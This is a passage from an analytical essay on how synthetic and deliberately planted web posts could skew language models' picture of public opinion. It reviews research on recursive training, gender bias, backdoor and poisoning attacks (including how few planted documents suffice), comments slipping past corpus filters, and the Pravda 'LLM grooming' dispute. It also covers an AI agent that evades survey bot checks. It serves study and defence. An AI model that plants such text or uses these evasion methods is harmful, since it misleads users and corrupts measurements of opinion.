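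The way the models generated text may matter too. GPT-2 always chose the most probable next token, which is the extreme case of low temperature and can turn a slight preference into a uniform choice. Kovač's models sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which weakens preferences. By the formula for two-sided posts, this temperature would turn a 60% share into 57% after one round and 51% after five. Kovač's team also excluded any token less than a fifth as probable as the most probable one, which could remove unusual and extreme continuations. Together, the team's two settings might produce a drift towards neutral tweets whatever the models' own politics. Nobody has tested this explanation. An easy first test would be to score the tweets and the news articles with both methods, and a second would be to rerun the chains with the generation settings exchanged.

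### Gender bias in synthetic biographies

Political lean is hard to score because people disagree about what counts as neutral. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied a bias for which neutrality is easier to define. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. In each of five rounds, the model received the first 30 tokens of each biography, wrote the rest, and trained on the results.

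After each round, the researchers gave the model human-written biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the share of women whose profession it identified correctly from the share of men. They averaged the squares of these differences, so a higher score means a larger gender gap.

When each model continued from the last, the gender-bias score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. The model increasingly followed stereotypes, favouring women when identifying nurses and men when identifying professors. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 42.1% to 32.1%, so by the end its general performance had declined too. The first round is better evidence that bias can grow without such a decline, because the gender-bias score had already risen to 15.8 while MMLU accuracy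 had dropped by only 0.2 points.

The results were clearer when each model restarted from the base model. The gender score ended at 17.9, and MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 points. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that bias can grow while a model keeps most of its general ability. The researchers argue that growing bias could be an early warning of collapse.

They also point out that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved throughout. This is weaker support than it sounds, because they calculated perplexity on each round's own training data, which was synthetic for every model after the first. If synthetic text grows more predictable, perplexity will fall even if the model is getting worse at predicting what people write.

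A model's bias score can also improve because the model has broken down. In another version, the model saw three sample biographies and wrote complete new ones. The gender score rose to 18.8 by the second round, then fell to 13.5 by the fifth, when MMLU accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that is guessing makes as many mistakes about men as about women. Wang, Cai and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where the gap between easy and hard problems shrank as models got worse overall.

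Different measures can give conflicting results for the same chain. In the version where the score rose to 19.4, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences on a separate test was slightly lower at the end than at the start. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), which followed a small Google model over three rounds, also found that its measures of bias diverged, and warned against relying on a single one.

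A model that learns to expect nurses to be women might also learn to link social groups with opinions, such as expecting shopkeepers to oppose closing the high street, and exaggerate these links in each round of training. None of the political experiments tested for this, because they scored texts without regard to who the supposed writers were.

### How far this applies to frontier models

The models in these experiments are much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots. Larger models might drift less because they represent more distinct viewpoints, or drift more because they learn patterns in their training data better. In the mathematics experiments, simulated user feedback slowed the decline of a model with 1.5 billion parameters but sped up the decline of one with 7 billion. This weakly supports the second possibility, but two models tested on one task can't establish a trend.

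In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues repeatedly continued the pre-training of somewhat larger models, from the OLMo-2 family, on text the models had generated. Without extra interventions, this improved neither perplexity nor performance on other tasks, which is some evidence that the problems of recursive training aren't limited to tiny models. But they measured ability, not political lean, so their results don't show whether repeated training shifts the lean of these larger models.

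The use of fine-tuning limits how well these results apply to pre-training more than the models' small size does. Each round of the tweet experiments used 4,000 texts of at most 200 tokens, or no more than 800,000 tokens. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would be about one token in seven million. The small models were also trained on these texts last, so no later training diluted their effect. A given synthetic share therefore likely has a larger effect in fine-tuning than in pre-training, at least on questions with a long written record.

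The chains were simpler than the real world in other ways. Real posts come from many models at once. Kovač and colleagues raised the number of models in each round from 1 to 20 and found that the effect of r on quality and diversity stayed broadly the same, but they didn't repeat that check for political lean. Their chains also had no people deciding which posts to publish or which models to stop using, and they covered only English text and American politics.

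Repeated training can pull text towards what the models tend to write, and fresh human text limits how far it shifts. I expect this general mechanism to carry over to other settings better than any of the numbers.

The experiments measured what models write, which is closest to a default opinion. None of the researchers asked a model what percentage of senators or voters held a view, so the tweets or articles could drift without a change in the model's estimates of public opinion. None of the training chains included post-training.

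## Posts planted to change what models say

The drift in those experiments was an unintended result of the models and the way researchers trained them. In poisoning, someone deliberately plants text to change what a model says. Ordinary AI-written posts come from many people with different prompts and purposes, so they cover many subjects and their slants partly cancel out. A poisoning campaign can instead devote all its text to one side of a single question.

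A model learns the same thing from a planted comment as from a sincere one with the same words, but intent still matters because it determines where the text is posted and which view it favors. Planted text need not be synthetic. If a press officer writes fifty comments by hand to influence a model, that is poisoning, even though the contamination rate stays at zero because no AI wrote them.

### Why a few posts can outweigh many

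In the high street example, adding 250 posts in favour of closure to 1,000 human posts raised the share in favour from 60% to 68%. If the 250 posts were spread over 250 disputes of the same size, one post each, they would raise the share in each by only about 0.04 percentage points. The effect also depends on the posts all taking the same side. If the 250 posts came from ordinary chatbot users and 65% of the posts were in favour, the share would rise by only one percentage point.

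Suppose a campaign plants n posts, all in favour, among H human posts of which a share h is in favour. To move the overall share by Δ, it needs

n = HΔ / (1 − h − Δ).

If every planted post supports the same view, raising that view's share of posts from 60% to 68% takes one planted post for every four that people have written. That would take 5 planted posts for a side street that people have discussed in 20 posts, and 250,000 for a national argument with a million posts.

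This arithmetic describes the corpus, but a model may learn nothing from five posts among trillions of tokens. A planted opinion needs enough copies for the model to learn it and few posts opposing it.

### What 250 documents can do

Research on backdoors has measured the first of those requirements almost in isolation. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean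 text as the smallest.

Earlier work had expressed the requirement as a percentage. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data could give a model specific behaviours. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% is about 6 billion tokens, whereas the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens.

The result from Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 comments can change a model's picture of public opinion. A trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so H is close to zero and nearly every document that contains the phrase is planted. A bigger corpus makes those documents a smaller share but adds no counterexamples. That probably explains much of the result, though Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. For an opinion about closing the high street, every post that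 argues the other way is a counterexample, and a bigger corpus is likely to contain more of them.

A campaign to misrepresent public opinion also has to achieve something different from a backdoor, which has no visible effect until someone types the trigger. The campaign has to change a model's answers to ordinary questions, and to shift the proportions of opinion the model reports instead of switching a behaviour on.

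Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training.

### Comments planted on ordinary web pages

Backdoor studies usually start with poisoned text already in the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how much poisoned text would reach the training data through public comment sections. They used stored copies of pages from a Common Crawl snapshot instead of posting on real sites.

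- Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% carried comments.
- When the researchers replaced those comments with planted ones, 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction.
- Of the pages that still contained one, 5.5% passed the filters behind Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus.

The chance that a crawled page ends up in the corpus with a planted comment on it is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

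Planted comments could in principle reach more documents in Dolma 3 than Wikipedia contributes, which is 0.067% of the total. They would add far less text per document, since the planted comments averaged 37.5 words and most encyclopaedia articles are much longer. The 0.13% figure is also closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that someone plants a comment on every page with a comment section. In a larger sample, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted comments without an account, and live sites may have spam protection that stored copies don't show. Other developers' filters might let through more or fewer planted comments.

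The filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. They also tested the effect of having a model rewrite web pages before training. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of rewritten documents, while the random characters of a gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2%. A planted opinion may be harder to teach a model than a trigger, but it is also harder to remove because it resembles an ordinary comment.

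The team then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included planted claims favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to new sentences praising the favoured company than to the same sentences with the names swapped.

When planted claims made up 0.1% of the training tokens, base models preferred the favoured name 19 to 21 points more often than models of the same size trained on clean text. After post-training on chat and safety examples, the difference was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. The table also includes results for lower shares. The numbers of planted tokens are calculated from the length of training, about 40 tokens per parameter.

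| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Effect on base model | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

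In the base models, the number of planted tokens predicts the effect better than their share of the training data does. About 250,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million and 709-million models by similar amounts, although the share was ten times higher in the smaller model. This fits the finding on backdoors and suggests that the absolute number matters for preferences too, at least where little other text compares the two names. The effect levelled off beyond a few million tokens.

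After post-training, the effect in the largest model no longer rose consistently with the planted share. It was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points as that share rose a hundredfold, so some of the remaining effect may be noise. In these tests, the claims were written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. When the claims appeared without speaker labels, which is closer to how people write comments, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

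That is the most reassuring result in the study, but it covers brand preferences in models far smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Results might differ for political opinions, because developers often train chatbots specifically on how to handle them. Some of the planted claims were about other people's views, for instance that pilots prefer Boeing, but the test measured which company the model favoured, not its estimate of the share of pilots who prefer Boeing.

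In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, described earlier, the effect of Chinese state-scripted news survived post-training much better than the effect of the planted claims in Graf's experiment. The news came in one concentrated batch, and post-training in English may have done little to change the model's answers in Chinese. Graf's planted claims were scattered through the corpus, and both the claims and the post-training were in English. Graf and colleagues also expect poisoning to be easier in languages with less text online.

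Waight and colleagues liken what they found to poisoning, except that it doesn't require intent. Only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated text came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer who removed official sites would miss them. A campaign of planted posts would create the same problem, though few campaigns could match this scale. The matched documents outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1.

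### Bias in text about something else

So far, planted text has been about the question it is meant to influence, but recent experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that it may not need to be. In these experiments, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait.

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated stories and computer code with deliberately biased models. They removed anything that mentioned the targeted group, first with a keyword filter and then with an AI judge that looked for indirect references. They fine-tuned three ordinary models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on what was left.

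To measure bias, they used questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as who probably planted a bomb. The correct answer is always "unknown". If b is the model's tendency to choose the stereotyped answer and a is the share of questions it gets right, the score is

b × (1 − a) × 100.

Training on the stories raised the average score across four stereotypes by 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. Code had a smaller effect, 7.9 points on average. The largest single increase was 46.3 points, for the stereotype that Muslims are dangerous, in a model trained on stories that never mentioned Muslims.

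These figures probably overstate what a developer would see. Each is the highest value the researchers found during fine-tuning, and each is compared with the original model, not with one trained on an unbiased model's stories. The biased model and the one that learned from it also came from the same family, whereas AI-written posts on the web come from many models. Those posts make up a small part of pre-training data, but here the biased text was all the fine-tuning data.

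Even so, the result weakens the assumption, used in the arithmetic for the high street, that only posts about the high street affect what a model learns about it. If unrelated text can carry biases, counting the opinions in a corpus will miss some of its influence, and a filter that removes posts expressing a planted opinion might not remove the whole effect. Nobody has yet shown this transfer with social media posts or with a model's estimates of public opinion.

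### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Although it publishes articles rather than social media posts, the dispute about it applies to any planted text. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, put the network at 150 domains and 3.6 million articles in 2024, in a report that the AI Incident Database reposted.

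The American Sunlight Project, a research group, argued in early 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". This is an inference about motive, and even if it is correct, the tactic may not work.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), examines the training side most closely. It found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The lab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages. The test required a very large base model that anyone can use, and the one the lab chose, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

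Tests on older propaganda gave mixed results. The lab gave Llama the opening of a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Llama could not reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

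A model may therefore never be trained on a given page in Common Crawl, or may be trained on it and still be unable to reproduce it. Word-for-word recall is an imperfect test of whether a model has adopted a claim. A model can absorb a claim without memorising any article that makes it. It can also continue an RT article accurately, because it is predicting the next word, and still reject the article's claim when a user asks about it.

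DFRLab expects the archived pages to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy, and it cites the finding on 250 documents as a reason for concern. But that finding concerned a trigger phrase with no competing text. On the war as a whole, Pravda's pages compete with an enormous amount of other reporting. They would be more likely to affect answers about an invented event that nobody else wrote about. Some developers also filter out the network's sites, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for one multilingual model.

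### Grooming or data voids

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit is the main source for the claim that the tactic was already working. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated those claims in about a third of their answers.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had relied on obscure ones, and had combined answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

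Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that matched stories found only on Pravda sites. If grooming had worked, the researchers argue, Pravda sites would have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. They instead blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic uses whatever it finds.

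This last step is weak because both explanations predict the same pattern, since planted text should work best where there is little else to read. Both can also be true of one answer, because someone may write false claims to groom models and those claims may get through because of a data void. Lawfare describes campaigns that exploit voids by repeating a story across many fringe sites. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

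Two newer audits give very different failure rates. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, with two questions about each. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only topics that mainstream outlets had barely covered.

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots or models | Result |
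|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims from Pravda sites | 10 | About a third of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | A mix of broad and narrow claims | 4 | 5% of answers supported the claim |
| NPR | Recent false stories | 6 | About three-quarters of answers debunked the story |
| GDI | Topics chosen as data voids | 2 | About 70% of answers repeated the claim |

The choice of questions and the definition of failure both explain much of the spread. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the source and expressed doubt. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated claims in 70% of its answers but presented them as true in 28% of those, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral Large presented claims as true in about 34% of all its answers. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, since few people ask about a story that appears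 only on such sites.

The largest audit fits the data-void explanation less well. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI assistants. The study, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, found that 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda sites accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and such citations were most common on well-documented topics.

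The answers were generally factual despite these citations. The citation rate also did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the language gap mainly to how assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. For a Russian speaker in Latvia, the language of the question probably matters more than the Pravda network's activity.

### Learned in training or found by searching

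All these audits tested systems that could search the web, so they provide little evidence of what the models had learned in training. In retrieval, a chatbot searches for pages when someone asks a question and reads them before it answers. Miller distinguishes between training and retrieval in *AI Manipulation* and points out that planting pages for retrieval works on the live web, without any change to the model.

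Dates can sometimes show whether a claim came from a model's training data or from a web search. GDI asked Mistral whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that Russian state media made in July 2026. The answer was yes, "as of August 2026". The claim almost certainly came from a search, because developers would hardly have had time to collect the articles, train a model on them and release it.

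When a chatbot answers from search results, a single planted page can be enough to change what it says. If a search finds three pages on a village and all three repeat the same ministry's statement, everything the chatbot reads about the village is planted. Influencing a model through its training data takes many copies, because each page is a small part of the corpus, but the result has no visible source and can last as long as the model. A developer can block a site from search results immediately, but removing something a model has learned is harder. Still, DFRLab goes too far in calling a full retrain the only fix, given how much post-training reduced the effect in Graf's larger models.

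Blocking sites may not be enough to keep false claims out of a model's answers, even in retrieval. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 matched answers, compared with 30 without the exclusion. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but other sites repeating the same claims could explain the result.

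Chatbots can also do better than the search engines they rely on. In NPR's test, they left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

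Nearly all the questions in these audits were about events. One of the few about public opinion was how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. It could give that answer because a petition has a count that someone might check. If a campaign plants comments about what a town thinks of its high street, and no pollster has surveyed residents, there is no fact-check for a chatbot to find or a model to learn from.

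## What developers, platforms and pollsters can do

Developers can keep AI-written posts out of training data or try to correct the model afterwards. Platforms can block or label some of these posts. Pollsters can measure opinion without relying on posts, although AI can now answer online surveys too.

### Filtering with detectors

A developer can use an AI detector to find and delete synthetic posts in the data it has collected. This addresses the second premise, that enough synthetic posts reach training data. Suppose 20% of the posts on a question are synthetic, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human posts. Deleting the flagged posts reduces the contamination rate c from 20% to about 2.5%.

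Detectors are much better at catching posts by careless users than posts by campaigns, which can fine-tune a model to write like real people. Filtering can therefore make the data less representative of human opinion. Suppose people have written 1,000 posts about the high street, 60% of them in favour of closing it to cars. Ordinary chatbot users add 200 synthetic posts, also 60% in favour, and a campaign adds 50, all in favour. This raises the share in favour to 61.6%. If a filter removes 90% of the ordinary users' synthetic posts and none of the campaign's, the share rises to 61.9%. The filter has deleted 180 of the 250 synthetic posts but moved the share slightly further from the human 60%, because the deleted posts had been diluting the campaign's.

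Filters also mistake some human posts for AI-written ones, which does more damage if those posts come mainly from one group. In 2023, Stanford researchers found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have improved greatly since then, but an overall error rate, such as Pangram's one in 10,000, doesn't show whose writing is still wrongly flagged.

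On a site with as little AI writing as Reddit, a biased filter could distort the measured level of support more than the AI posts it is meant to remove. Suppose native speakers wrote 800 of the 1,000 human posts, with 55% in favour, and non-native speakers wrote the other 200, with 80% in favour. Overall, 60% of the posts are in favour. If a filter wrongly removes 1% of the native speakers' posts and 20% of the non-native speakers', support among the remaining posts falls to 59.2%, an error of 0.8 points. If synthetic posts make up 2% of the total and 90% of them are in favour, leaving them in causes an error of only 0.6 points.

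Developers can check for this bias by running the filter on posts from before ChatGPT's release. Nearly every flag will be a mistake, so comparing flag rates across forums and dialects would show whose writing the filter tends to remove wrongly. Filtering also removes AI-assisted posts that express their authors' real opinions, and this test can't measure that loss.

### Old archives, comments and source weights

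Developers can also keep using text saved before ChatGPT came out. The date it was saved matters more than the date on the page, because a site's owner can rewrite a page and leave the old date on it.

Old archives don't cover new questions or recent changes of opinion, and new independent archives are becoming harder to make. Reddit's move to a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, 2026, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*) may keep out both scrapers and people who want to preserve a dated copy of a discussion.

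Developers could also separate comments from the page they appear on. Filters such as those for Olmo 3 mostly judge whole pages, so a planted comment can get through because the article above it is good. Once comments are separated, a developer could filter each one, give comments less weight or leave them out.

Filtering individual comments would be difficult, because detectors are least reliable on short texts. Leaving out all comments would remove the planted ones, but also many of the arguments that ordinary people make in their own words.

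Developers can give more weight to platforms with less AI writing, which doesn't require them to judge individual posts. If GPTZero is right that 42% of LinkedIn posts and about 5% of Reddit posts are AI-written, a collection drawn equally from the two sites would be 23.5% AI-written, and one drawn 90% from Reddit and 10% from LinkedIn would be 8.7%. But the second collection mostly represents Reddit users, whose opinions may differ from LinkedIn users' so much that the reweighting distorts the balance of opinion more than the AI-written posts did.

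Developers can also leave the data alone and change how the model learns from it, which addresses the fourth premise. *FORTIFAI* (Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that a model gives unusually high probabilities to text it wrote. Its training method ignores any token the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9. In experiments with this method, Llama and Gemma models could train on over 2.3 times more synthetic data before their performance collapsed.

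The tests covered knowledge, reasoning and grammar, but not opinion. In the high street example, the method would do nothing about a shift from 60% to 68%, because both figures are below the 90% threshold. It might also exaggerate the rare views it preserves. Suppose 95% of posts continue with "good" and 5% with "bad". Once the model gives "good" a probability above 90%, it stops learning from the "good" posts but keeps learning from the "bad" ones. The probability of "good" would settle at about 90%, doubling the apparent opposition from 5% to about 10%.

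### What platforms can check

Platforms can address the first premise, that many posts are synthetic and pass as human. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when it already suspects that there isn't one. Such a check could stop software that runs accounts for many invented people, if the accounts look suspicious.

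Requiring all users to prove they are human would catch more automated accounts, but it might drive away people who speak openly only when they are anonymous, and their opinions would disappear from the posts. Even a perfect check would miss real people who paste in chatbot answers. A check might do more against fake votes if it made accounts harder to buy in bulk. Novaknown estimates that about 40 cents buys enough upvotes to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote.

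LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button in July 2026. The company uses the responses to tune its models and improve people's feeds, according to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This may do little to keep AI text out of training data, because a post that LinkedIn shows to fewer people can still be in its archive. Readers are also poor at recognising AI text, and some may report posts only because they disagree with them.

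Blocking a comment before it appears is more useful, because no one can then collect it from the site. LinkedIn says it blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day, but that figure doesn't show how many get through. The company also replaced its "enhance your post" tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice. This could help with the third premise, because a proofreading tool is less likely to alter people's opinions.

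Most other platforms' measures have little to do with written opinion. Of the eight platforms covered in Hutchinson's *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (2026), only Reddit and LinkedIn had taken steps that mainly concern text. The other six dealt with things like AI videos, image remixes and payments to creators.

### Watermarks and the EU's marking rules

If AI companies marked their models' output, developers could remove synthetic posts without guessing from the style. Plain text has no file data to hold a label, as images do, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the favoured tokens than would be expected by chance.

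Suppose 60% of the tokens in watermarked text come from the favoured half, compared with 50% in human text. Over n tokens, the excess is on average

(0.6 − 0.5)√n / 0.5 = 0.2√n

standard deviations. A cut-off of 4 would wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000. An average watermarked text reaches that cut-off at 400 tokens, while a 50-token comment reaches only 1.4.

A watermark check is fairer than an ordinary detector because the secret pattern it looks for doesn't depend on whether the writer is a native speaker. But someone can weaken the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text, or avoid it by running a downloadable model that doesn't add one.

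The EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI output since 2 August 2026. An amending law gave companies until 2 December to comply for AI systems already on the market, the only extension it granted for the Act's transparency rules, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. That period has now ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

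The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, but the Code exempts "very short text". The law firm Freshfields takes this to mean anything under 200 tokens, which would include most comments.

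The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who has to mark or disclose what. They are not binding. When the Commission approved the draft in July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. The table applies the guidelines and the Code to different kinds of posts.

| Post | Hidden mark required? | Disclosure to readers required? |
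|---|---|---|
| A person pastes in a long chatbot answer | Yes | No, if the use is purely personal |
| A person pastes in a two-line chatbot answer | No | No, if the use is purely personal |
| A person has a model translate or lightly correct their own post | No | No |
| An AI bot replies to people on a social network | Yes, if the text is long enough | Yes |
| An organisation publishes AI text about a public issue | Yes, if the text is long enough | Yes, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

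The exemption for translation is good for opinion data, because developers can remove watermarked posts without losing people who write in another language and have their posts translated. The exemption for short text is a problem, because much disagreement takes place in short replies, and this filter would miss the AI-written ones.

Platforms that only host other people's posts don't have to mark AI-written text under the Act, although the guidelines encourage them to preserve existing marks. Text generated before 2 August 2026 doesn't need a mark, so most synthetic posts from the first few years after ChatGPT's release will stay unmarked. The Code also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified expert users, so a developer can't count on checking billions of pages for every other company's watermark.

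### Checking models against surveys

Developers can use surveys to address the fifth premise, that the distortion reaches the finished model's estimates of public opinion. Probability surveys, in which researchers choose people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, are best for this. A developer can test the model's estimates against the survey results, train the model to match them, or have the chatbot look up the latest poll.

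Testing a model on survey questions can reveal errors in how it represents public opinion, whether they come from AI-written posts or another cause, such as who posts, but it can't show which cause is responsible. A model may also do well because it has memorised the answers, so developers should keep some questions out of its training and use them only for testing.

Detecting small shifts requires large surveys. With 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error for an evenly split question is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect an eight-point error. For a view that 3% of people hold, the margin is about 1 point, so if a model estimated that share at 2.4%, a survey of this size couldn't show that the model was wrong. Reducing the margin to 0.6 points would take about 3,100 people, and few pollsters would pay for that on a local question such as closing a high street.

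### When AI answers the survey

Surveys are a good check only if humans answer them. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person. The agent evaded checks designed to expose software, such as logic puzzles and trick questions, 99.8% of the time. Westwood writes that such agents can also be "trivially programmed" to push a survey's results in one direction (quoted in Euronews, *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling*, 2025).

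In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than operating unnoticed in a survey company's panel. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch track respondents over time, check their devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code, which prevents others from testing the claims. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise it.

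A study funded by Prolific suggests that AI respondents are still rare on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. It flagged around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small tasks. The flagged responses were mostly of poor quality, which suggests they came from older scripted bots, since chatbots did better than people on nearly all the study's measures.

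In a test, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Even with no errors among the 124 human surveys, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so the flags at the 12 companies could all be mistakes. A more serious gap is that the five AI systems tested didn't include Westwood's agent, which was built to avoid detection. Westwood also points out that outside researchers can't check the detector, much as Rothschild and colleagues can't check the agent.

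Both sides could be right, because Westwood showed what an agent can do and the Prolific study estimated how often AI answers surveys now. If people are evenly split and all the AI answers take one side, the contamination formula, c(s − h), gives a shift of half a point for a 1% AI share and eight points for a 16% share.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad filling in surveys for money, some with little English. Genuine respondents may also use a chatbot to write their answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* compared answers people wrote before ChatGPT's release with AI-generated ones and found the AI answers more uniform and more positive, especially about social groups.

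Random selection protects a survey from bots better than puzzles do, because someone running a thousand agents can't sign them up. It doesn't stop an invited person from asking a chatbot for answers, so pollsters may also need to interview some people by phone or in person and compare the results. That costs more and takes longer. But if a developer used a contaminated survey to correct a model, the model would learn the survey's error, and testing it against the same survey wouldn't reveal the problem.

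### Whether post-training makes cleaning unnecessary

Developers might be able to leave synthetic posts in the corpus and correct the model in post-training, which removed most of the effect of planted claims in Graf and colleagues' largest model. This would be cheaper than cleaning the corpus and training a new base model.

Post-training may hide the distortion in a model's default opinions without removing it elsewhere. For example, rewarding a model for giving percentages that match polls would correct its population estimates, but it might still give distorted answers when a user asks it to reply as a shopkeeper.

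A general correction can also make accurate estimates wrong. Suppose synthetic posts have moved a model's estimate on one question from 60% to 68%. Post-training can restore 60% by multiplying the odds by about 0.71. But the same correction would lower a correct estimate of 60% on another question to about 51%. To avoid this, developers need to know which questions the synthetic posts affected and by how much.

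When a national question has recent, reliable polls, developers would probably spend their money better on post-training the model to match them, or having it look them up, than on trying to find every synthetic post. Most local disputes and the views of many small groups are not polled, so developers have no accurate figure to train towards, and the quality of the posts in the training data matters much more.
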